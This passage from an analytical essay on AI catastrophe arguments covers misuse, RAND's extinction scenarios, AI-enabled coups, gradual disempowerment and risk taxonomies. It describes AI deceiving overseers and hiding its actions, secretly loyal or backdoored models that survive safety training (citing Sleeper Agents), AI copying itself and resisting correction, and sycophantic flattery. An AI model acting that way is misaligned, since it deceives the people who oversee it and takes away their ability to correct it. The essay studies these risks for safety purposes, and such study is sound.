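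But the models in the trial also often gave plausible answers that were wrong, according to Joe Torres, one of the researchers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the American think tank RAND, confirms that this happened frequently. It also finds that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If wrong advice stopped many of the novices, a repeat of the trial today might turn out differently.

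Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They base this on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their SecureBio colleagues. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which its designers had expected to be hard. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with the materials provided, so the barrier was real in mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

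### Developers' judgments, and who checks them

AI companies promise in advance to strengthen safeguards if a model might cross a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would give such help, according to Hindustan Times. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the models would help. The trial, which used models from the same three companies that year, suggests that any help they gave was modest.

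Later judgments have been more alarming. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra is another example.

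The companies made these judgments about their own products, and outsiders have checked only parts of them. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). No user had asked for those attacks, but they show skill that a malicious user could exploit. In biology, the institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. That finding covers only what models write, which the trial showed can be very different from what a novice does with it.

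AI's help to experts probably matters more for human survival than its help to novices. Known diseases have killed enormous numbers of people without coming close to killing everyone, so extinction would almost certainly require something new. The trial gives no information about that. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which specialized AI models composed complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and experts made them. But such models can be fairly small, so restricting access to the big chatbots wouldn't restrict access to these models.

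Safeguards do not stop all misuse. Developers forbid terrorist use, block suspicious questions, monitor accounts and vet people who want the most advanced capabilities. Yet Boko Haram militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, partly for combat operations and for designing explosive devices, according to University of Cambridge research reported by The Irish Times. Explosives kill far fewer people than a pandemic could, but this case shows that people who want to kill will turn to these tools and sometimes get what they need.

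### Cyberattacks

Governments may gain the most from misusing AI for cyberattacks. Michael Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), written for RAND, starts from the old puzzle of why cyber weapons have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that theorists predicted. An attacker might shut down one radar station during an air raid, but keeping the power off across a country for weeks is much harder. Sulmeyer gives three reasons: attackers can't predict the effects of their operations with confidence, they have to work within complicated secrecy rules, and they never have enough experts.

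He expects AI agents to help most with the shortage of experts, because a company or government can run thousands of copies of a skilled agent, whereas training one skilled person takes years. He expects less change in the other two, so a government could become able to launch far more attacks without understanding their effects much better. That is dangerous when the target is a power grid that hospitals and water pumps depend on.

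Cyberattacks are unlikely to end humanity on their own. They leave fields, buildings and most people intact, and engineers can begin repairs within hours. They could kill far more people by setting off something else, such as an accidental nuclear war.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study published in May 2025, is the most detailed attempt to find out how anybody could use AI to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse of civilization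 that left survivors.

Vermeer's team first considered nuclear war. AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons if a government put it into the chain of command, if it deceived the people in charge, or if it took control of the weapons without permission. But the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction this way. They thought some people would survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, because the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

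The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves. An attacker would have to find and kill them, which an AI could do only with human helpers or very capable robots. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out either.

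The climate scenario gave the most surprising result. The team thought people could survive if ordinary climate change accelerated, by moving toward the poles if necessary. But industry can also make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organize chemical production on that scale and hide its purpose, its actions and their effects from everyone who monitors the atmosphere. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they admitted it was unclear what AI would contribute.

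From these scenarios, Vermeer's team drew up four things that an AI would need:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that do the killing
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep going once there were no humans left to maintain it

They concluded that extinction was implausible unless someone or something deliberately sought it, and that even then the obstacles were immense. Vermeer says it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone. He opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits, but he supports safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics.

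People who cite the study as proof that AI can't cause extinction overstate its findings. The team tried to prove its own hypothesis wrong, and its climate scenario may have done so. The team also considered the scenarios mainly one at a time. It acknowledges that an attacker could combine them, for example by using nuclear weapons where survivors of a plague had gathered, and that a small group of survivors might die in the next natural disaster.

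The study also uses a narrow definition, which covers only attacks on a world that can still defend itself. A system or group that had already taken control of the world could kill the rest of humanity slowly, by any means, without having to overcome anyone's defences. The study therefore doesn't show how likely that is.

### When people supply the aims

Vermeer's list is about an AI acting for itself, but people could supply several of the items. Carlsmith's 2021 argument concerned systems that make plans and understand how power would affect those plans. One response is that a very capable AI with no aims of its own would also be enough for a catastrophe if malicious people decided what to attack, when to act and how to hide.

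The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, had no aims of its own and did what its makers had designed it to do. Its makers, whom most experts believe to have been American and Israeli agencies, spent years on the planning and intelligence. An AI that could do the same in biology, finance and persuasion would be a much more general weapon. The idea that people supply the aims fits what has happened in biology so far, where there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

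If this argument is right, the danger could arrive before AI systems have stable aims, and alignment research might not prevent it, because an attacker wants a system that obeys.

Human attackers have weaknesses that an autonomous AI wouldn't have. They recruit helpers, spend money, send messages and lose their nerve, all of which makes them easier for the police to catch. AI may remove part of this protection by replacing some of the people involved. If each member of a plot independently has a 10 percent chance of giving it away, a plot of 20 people has a 12 percent chance of staying secret (0.9²⁰). If AI does the work of 17 of them, the chance rises to 73 percent (0.9³).

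Institutional failure can do great harm even without malice. In 1979 a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people. With AI, a company might release a model whose filters don't work, a supplier might fail to check who is ordering dangerous DNA, and a health ministry might ignore the first cases. Each of these failures could let an attack or an accident become a global catastrophe. But Vermeer says none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Either malice or institutional failure may be enough for a very large disaster, but extinction probably requires both.

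### Killing most people and killing everyone

Human attackers can't easily supply the remaining item on Vermeer's list, the ability to keep going after everyone is dead. Attackers who die in their own plague can't hunt down the communities that escaped it. If they survive with a vaccine or a bunker, humanity isn't extinct. They could try to build robots to finish the killing without them, but the robots would have to repair themselves and run their own power supply.

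It is much easier to establish that misuse could cause mass casualties than that it could cause extinction, because an attack would need to reach only some people. Disease has also killed millions before. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, after Europeans introduced it. Critics of the mass-casualty claim accept that a new disease could do something similar, and mostly argue about how much AI contributes.

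For extinction, how many people a disease infects matters more than how deadly it is. If one person in a thousand never catches it, about eight million people survive, even if it kills everyone else. To reduce the population to 80,000, the upper end of Luisa Rodriguez's threshold for likely extinction, an attack would have to kill all but one person in 100,000, including people on remote islands, on ships and in Antarctic research stations. COVID-19 spread extremely well, and at first nobody was trying to keep it out, but it still took until December 2020 to reach Antarctica.

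Actors who want everyone dead are also far rarer than actors who want many people dead, so the calculation about many actors gives a different answer for extinction. If a million people have the skill and one in 100,000 would use it for mass killing, there are ten such people. If only one in 100 million wants to kill everyone, including their own family and followers, the expected number is 0.01. Most terrorists have a cause and want some people to survive and benefit from it. Even Aum's leader predicted an apocalypse that his followers would survive. Governments have more resources than any cult, but a government that released an uncontrollable plague would be killing its own citizens.

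An attacker might cause more death than they intended. Someone who wanted to kill a million people with a contagious disease couldn't reliably stop it at a million. The fact that few people want extinction is therefore less reassuring for diseases than for weapons whose effects stay where an attacker aims them, though nobody would be trying to infect the last survivors if the disease spread further than intended.

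### What defenders can do with AI

Defenders can also use AI. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that the lab will use AI to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and try to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's digest *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* covers new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA and a company that says its model can recognize both natural and engineered pathogens.

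RAND researchers warn that no single safeguard will be enough and recommend several layers, including restricting access to dangerous capabilities, screening orders for materials, detecting misuse, deterring attackers and responding to attacks. If four independent layers each stopped 70 percent of attempts instead of 50 percent, the share getting through would fall from about 6 percent to under 1 percent. That could make up for a large increase in attempts, but only if attackers can't get around several layers at once. Stealing material from a laboratory, for example, would bypass order screening.

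In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a flaw first can often patch millions of computers within days. Biological defense is slower because it also faces physical bottlenecks. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing it and starting to supply the public took until December. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little of that time. It would do more good by spotting an outbreak weeks earlier. It would also do more good if governments had already built vaccine factories and stored enough protective equipment to keep essential workers alive while they waited for a vaccine.

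## The argument from concentrated power

Far more people have wanted to rule humanity than to kill all of it. According to the argument from concentrated power, AI could let a small group take control without the many helpers that rulers have always needed, and keep it permanently.

### Why rulers need other people

Rulers cannot collect taxes, staff prisons and hold the capital alone, so they depend on people who might refuse. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

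Officials and workers can refuse too. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Workers went on a general strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after four days.

Refusal often fails to check a ruler, because it works only when too many people refuse for the ruler to replace them. When China's leaders sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into the city. His superiors replaced him, and other commanders obeyed.

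Suppose a coup needs ten army units, and each commander independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing. A plotter who can replace up to two commanders who refuse has a 38 percent chance of getting all ten units. If machines let the plotter replace up to five, the chance rises to 95 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so they tend to refuse together or hardly at all. But the example shows how AI could remove much of the protection that refusals provide without replacing a whole army.

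### How AI could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research non-profit. They focus mainly on future systems that surpass human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design.

In the simplest case, a leader replaces people with AI loyal only to that leader. A president might deploy robot soldiers and automated officials that take orders only from the president's office, then cancel an election. This would work only if the machines were good enough for the job and nobody else in the chain of command could veto an order. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

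Davidson and colleagues propose that AI in government and the military should follow the law rather than whoever gives the order, and should refuse to help with a coup. If developers built such systems, coups could become harder, since bribes and threats to family, which can sway soldiers and officials, would not work on them. But someone would still have to decide what the law required, and a leader who had filled the courts with supporters could obtain a ruling that made the order legal.

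The loyalty could also be secret. Someone senior at an AI company might train a system to behave normally until it had a chance to put that person in power, and then sell the system to the armed forces. If AI systems help to build their successors, one with a secret loyalty could pass it on. The plotter would need deep access to the training process, colleagues would have to fail to notice, and the loyalty would have to survive every test.

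Experiments suggest that hidden behavior can survive some tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. But in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams discovered an objective that the researchers had planted in a model. The three successful teams could study the model itself and its training data, while the team that failed could only send it messages. An outside audit is therefore much more useful if the company gives the auditors full access.

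Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model can't control everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives another reason to worry about automated armies. A cyberattack on ordinary forces can disable them, but one on AI-controlled forces could give the attacker, possibly a foreign enemy, control of them.

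A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when AI takes over its research and makes progress ten times as fast. In the three months before the rival reaches the same point, the company makes progress that would once have taken two and a half years. Its executives, or officials who controlled the project, could then use vast numbers of expert AI workers to hack, plan and design weapons.

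They would have to do this without anyone stopping them, and they would still have to build any weapon they planned. Factories take time to build, and a government that became suspicious could cut off a data center's electricity. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share their strongest systems with several outside parties, record how employees use those systems, and apply the rules against misuse even to senior staff. They also want governments to oversee the projects closely.

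Many of these safeguards depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. A chief executive who can order an audit may also be able to dismiss the auditors, and a government that oversees a company may want to use the company's AI for its own coup. Firm rules are probably easiest to adopt early, while nobody knows who will be able to break them.

### What would make it permanent

Most coups are not existential catastrophes, even when the new rulers murder thousands of people. The Greek colonels held power for seven years and the Argentine junta for less than eight, and both countries are now democracies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it.

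A seizure of power would meet Bostrom's definition only if it prevented recovery everywhere, so that no other country could make up for what was lost. Permanent rule by someone who let people build a good civilization would be unjust, but might not be an existential catastrophe.

"Lock-in" means that some feature of a society, such as who holds power or which values it follows, can no longer change. If a regime has a probability *h* of falling each year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. A regime with a 5 percent annual risk of falling has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a century. A regime would need an annual risk of about 0.07 percent to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

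In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process. He found that coups by insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16.

A loyal AI army would protect a dictator from coups, the most common of these dangers. Suppose the annual risk of losing power is 5 percent and the causes occur in the same proportions as in Svolik's count. If AI eliminated coups, the risk would fall to about 1.6 percent, which gives a 20 percent chance of lasting a century. If it eliminated everything except foreign intervention, the chance would be 77 percent for a century but still only about 7 percent for 1,000 years. Svolik counted leaders, many of whom gave way to another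 dictator, so regimes tend to last longer than this. Even so, AI would have to remove almost every cause of failure before a regime became permanent.

**Succession.** Rulers have always died eventually, and their heirs often quarrel or want something different. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could keep enforcing a founder's wishes, because engineers can copy software exactly and check the copies against one another. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year. A single copy would have a 63 percent chance of becoming corrupted within 1,000 years. With three copies, and a yearly check that repairs any one that differs from the other two, the chance that two become corrupted in the same year is about 0.3 percent over the same period.

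However, copying also preserves mistakes. If the founder had misjudged the AI's goal, the regime would preserve the wrong goal, and the founder might immediately lose power to the AI. The founder's instructions would also have to make sense in situations the founder never imagined. A dictator who wants to rule forever through AI therefore has to solve the alignment problem better than someone who can correct the system later.

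**Revolt.** A regime with machine soldiers wouldn't have to rely on people who might hesitate to fire on a crowd that included their relatives. Strikes would do little if AI did the work, and better surveillance could let the police arrest organizers before anyone marched. A regime that ran on AI would have new weaknesses, since people might sabotage power lines or chip factories, but I think AI could weaken revolt more than any of the other causes.

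**Outside rivals.** North Korea shows that a regime can last for decades without being an existential catastrophe. The Kim family has held power since 1948, through two successions and a severe famine in the 1990s, and its nuclear weapons now help deter an invasion. But it rules only about 26 million of the world's roughly eight billion people, and the rest can carry on without it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country or company at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance by taking sources of power that nobody yet uses. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* extends this argument to other star systems. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first might keep it indefinitely. But strong defenses would protect every owner, so they would preserve the existing distribution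 of power, whether power was divided or a dictatorship already controlled everything.

The Soviet Communist Party had no rivals at home for most of its rule, but economic failure helped bring it down. Dictators often plan badly because subordinates tell them what they want to hear. Forethought expects advanced AI to improve forecasting so much that rulers would be much less likely to lose their influence by mistake. That seems reasonable for harvests or fuel supplies, but less convincing for politics, where opponents can use forecasts too. A sycophantic AI might also flatter a dictator more skillfully than human ministers do.

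A dictatorship that lasts for generations therefore looks much easier to create than one that lasts forever. The argument that a dictatorship could last forever depends mainly on one group first defeating every outside rival, because outside rivals are the threat that AI used within a single country can do least to counter.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without them. People visibly influence these systems through votes and consumer choices, but the systems' dependence on human work may matter more. People overlook this dependence because they have never seen a society without it.

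In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers have wages to spend on it. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would produce for whoever had money. A company that insisted on human managers would fall behind competitors whose AI made faster and better decisions. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task, so workers might see little reason to worry until late in the process.

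In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose influence. If people's income doubled while the economy grew fortyfold, their share would fall from 100 percent to 5 percent. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, leaving them hungry even as the economy boomed.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has encouraged governments to build schools and extend the vote. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Suppose a repressive law would reduce what citizens produce by a fifth. A government that gets 90 percent of its revenue from their work would lose 18 percent of its revenue, but one that gets 10 percent this way would lose only 2 percent.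 Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

The comparison with oil states has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. Dependence on taxpayers may matter more for creating democratic institutions than for keeping them, in which case existing democracies would have some protection.

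Culture is the least obvious of the three. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to organisms that need human hosts. A belief that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems create, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human communities to sustain it. Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Sydney did little harm, but users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

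These systems may not keep one another in check. If a government taxed AI companies to pay an income to everyone who had lost their wages, for example, citizens would depend on the government for money while it no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies could use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion in favor of more automation, much as tobacco companies once used theirs to protect smoking, and more automation would make them richer still. Nobody has to plan the result, because each company and each country adopts AI to avoid falling behind the others.

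### Objections to the gradual argument

The main objection is that AI companies have human owners. If the systems do what the owners want, the owners receive the profits, and a few people will probably become extremely powerful rather than everyone losing power. Shareholders already receive dividends from businesses they barely understand.

Defenders answer that ownership can become a formality, as in Britain, where the tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name but the king can't decide how to spend it. This example supports them less than it seems to, because British monarchs gave up much of their power when other people fought them for it, which resembles a takeover more than a gradual drift. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled after an invasion.

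Critics also think that people with obedient AI advisers would probably see what was happening. People could ask their advisers where current trends were leading and what to do about it. Knowing this wouldn't be enough to get them out of a multipolar trap, but AI might help competitors find and enforce an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues assume that the links between economy, state and culture will mostly spread problems from one to another. But people start with control of all three, so the same links could also help them keep it.

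Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decide whether to walk through. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the outcome as inevitable, but it is less reassuring when a country fears that its enemy has already adopted the technology.

It is also unclear why the loss would be irreversible. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to undo than a dictatorship in that no ruler's death or defeat would end it, but easier in that nobody would be deliberately guarding it and a government that still commanded its army could order changes. The argument is strongest if the army has also come to depend on AI that humans can't replace or overrule.

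Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. These measurements would also help show whether they are right. They report that labor's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so the decline they fear was not yet visible in that figure when they wrote.

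### Who controls frontier AI

The most capable AI models need enormous computing power, and a few companies own most of it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Not all of that is for AI. Epoch AI, a research organization, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

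Jedlička writes that seven technology giants and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research, with support from banks and government agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models, are not among the seven, but they rely on companies in that group for investment and computing power.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit these companies' control. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The gap in points can't be converted into months. A short lag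 makes it harder for one company to dominate, but three months could matter much more if AI research accelerates sharply. A rival that downloads a large open-weight model also needs expensive computers to run it at scale.

Companies already reserve some abilities for themselves or selected customers. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Companies have good reasons to restrict a model that can break into computers, but such restrictions also create the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. They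 therefore want several outside parties to have the strongest systems, rather than the general public or the company alone.

Governments are important customers of AI companies. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Buying from four companies fits the advice to use several suppliers, but competition among them to remove restrictions would defeat the purpose of that advice.

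An AI company can refuse a government, as General Xu did, but the government can look for another supplier. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits.

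*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any kind of government. It compares AI systems across ten stages of their development and use, and finds features that expand the state's coercive power, make officials less accountable or provide safeguards in name only. Many small, separate systems can support these practices just as effectively as one central system, and they escape oversight more easily because they are scattered. Dividing government AI among agencies and suppliers may therefore make everyday abuses harder to notice, even if it also makes a coup harder.

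### Market power and political control

None of this shows that AI companies have political control. A dominant company can charge high prices and keep competitors out, but a government can still tax it, break it up or imprison its executives. Political control means being able to make people obey. To have it, a company would need power over the police, the army or the courts, or a government so dependent on the company's AI that no official dared to act against the company.

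Writers on AI often treat inequality and tyranny together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts the centralization of power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits in the same category, so someone who considers that category serious may be worried about inequality, tyranny or both. One anonymous participant connected them by imagining that the three largest AI companies collect huge amounts of data and sell it to a government for surveillance, though in that example only the government can arrest people.

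Grey and Segerie separate corporate from state concentration, but expect both to leave individuals with less control over their lives. They argue that AI's advantages compound until competition disappears, and that this will be nearly impossible to reverse. So far, competition has continued. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all had models at or near the top, and Xiaomi has come close with a model it gives away. This is evidence that no monopoly exists now, but it tells us little about whether one will exist by 2030, because the enormous cost of data centers could still drive most of these companies out.

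Political power could also become concentrated while the market stayed competitive. A president who wanted loyal AI soldiers could buy them from whichever of ten companies offered the fewest restrictions. Market competition is therefore a less useful measure of the danger than who can give orders to the AI that governments use, who else sees those orders, and whether people who object could block them. In late 2026, human soldiers and officials still carried out most government orders in every major country, so a would-be dictator had to persuade them.

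## How the four arguments compare

The table compares the four arguments in their usual forms. Its last column covers the amplification argument, in which AI leaves people more divided and less able to act together.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentrated power | Amplified division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability required | Planning and acting well enough to defeat human correction | Expert help with weapons; far more for extinction | Replacing soldiers, officials or researchers | Conversation and convincing fakes, which AI can already produce |
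| Whose intention drives the harm | The AI system's | A malicious user's | A small group's, or nobody's if the loss is gradual | Usually nobody's |
| Speed | Possibly sudden, after years of good behavior | Days to months | Days for a coup, decades for a gradual loss | Years, then the speed of the war or pandemic that follows |
| Most likely endpoint | Loss of control, which may be permanent | Mass death with survivors | A long dictatorship | A badly handled global catastrophe |
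| Reversibility | Low once AI can resist correction | High, unless nearly everyone dies | Low if no outside rival remains | High, unless division leads to something worse |
| Strongest evidence | The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | Past attacks, and AI's scores on virology tests | The history of coups and of soldiers who refused orders | Experiments on flattery and learned bias |
| Weakest step | From bad behavior to permanent loss of control | From mass killing to extinction | From a long dictatorship to a permanent one | From divided beliefs to a disaster without recovery |
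| What would prevent it | Better training, monitoring and the power to halt systems | Limits on access, DNA screening, fast outbreak response | Several holders of the best AI, outside audits | Accurate assistants, shared evidence, enforceable agreements |

Reversibility matters most, because a disaster is existential only if it is permanent. An AI system that had escaped human control could keep working to stop people from regaining it. A dictator could keep arresting opponents, but would be easier to outlast than an AI system that can copy itself. Survivors of a plague, or of a crisis mishandled because of public distrust, would face hardship, but no opponent would be trying to stop them from recovering.

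The lack of disasters so far is less reassuring about risks that require more capable AI than exists today. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, so the fact that nobody has lost control of one is only weak evidence against the misalignment argument. But hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots for years. If chatbots made cooperation much harder, some sign of it should be appearing by now, though it would be hard to recognize without a similar world without chatbots for comparison.

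Some defenses work only against people who intend harm. Police can infiltrate a terrorist group, and the threat of prison deters some attackers, but neither helps with a flattering chatbot whose maker and users all mean well.

Speed matters less than it seems to, because although a slow process gives people more time to respond, they might be too divided to use it.

### Where fragmentation falls in existing classifications

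Researchers classify AI's dangers in several ways, and they put fragmentation in different categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of risk: malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organizations, and rogue AI. It puts the erosion of "consensus reality" under malicious use because it focuses on deliberate propaganda. The same category includes irreversible concentration of power through censorship and surveillance. Coordination failure is listed under competitive races.

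This does not obviously cover an honest user whose assistant flatters them into error. The proposed remedies have the same gap. Restricting access to the most dangerous models might stop a terrorist, but it would do nothing about a chatbot that its maker wants everyone to use. Hendrycks and colleagues do expect severe misuse to destabilize society and make other risks worse.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's 2019 Lawfare essay, "Thinking About Risks From AI", added structural risk to the older categories of accidents and misuse. For example, some historians think railways made the First World War more likely, because an army that mobilized first could gain an advantage. This didn't require any train to malfunction or anyone to misuse one. Amplified division and gradual disempowerment are structural risks in this sense, while a coup is misuse. But the category is so broad that we learn little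 about how dangerous a risk is by calling it structural.

A more detailed scheme comes from Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. It describes each risk on seven dimensions instead of putting it in one category. Chin applies the scheme to six risks, including biological weapons and gradual loss of control, but not to fragmentation. By Chin's definitions, amplified division would look like this:

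| Dimension | Biological weapons (Chin's description) | Amplified division |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate | Unintended |
| Competency | AI succeeds at its task | AI succeeds at its task |
| Entity | Humans | Humans and AI together |
| Polarity | One agent | Many agents |
| Linearity | A direct chain of events | Feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Mainly those involved | Spreads to others |
| Order | A first effect | A consequence of earlier effects |

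The two risks differ on six of the seven dimensions, which helps explain why measures against one do so little about the other. People can stop a direct chain of events by blocking any link in it, but for risks that involve feedback, Chin recommends methods that examine the whole system. Some of the descriptions are debatable, such as the claim that a biological weapon mainly affects those involved. An epidemic would kill people who had nothing to do with the attack.

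In October 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separated the ways AI could do harm from the outcomes that might follow, which are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The paper gives information disorder its own heading, alongside infrastructure failure, military escalation and concentration of power. It also describes information disorder as amplifying the others, for example when people distrust emergency broadcasts during a pandemic, so adding up the headings might count it twice. The paper recommends judging information disorder by its effect on coordination, since the amount of AI-made content is a poor measure of harm. AI may write 9 percent of news articles, but by that standard this matters little unless the articles change how people respond to a danger.

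The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts deliberate manipulation under malicious use, and threats to human autonomy, such as relying too much on AI, under systemic risks. Flattery could count as a malfunction, because developers generally don't want it. Parts of the amplification argument therefore fall under all three categories.

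Fragmentation has no settled place in lists of AI risks, but that isn't evidence that it is harmless. People often draw up these lists to decide who should do what, and a condition that makes many other dangers worse doesn't fit them well.

### What experts expect

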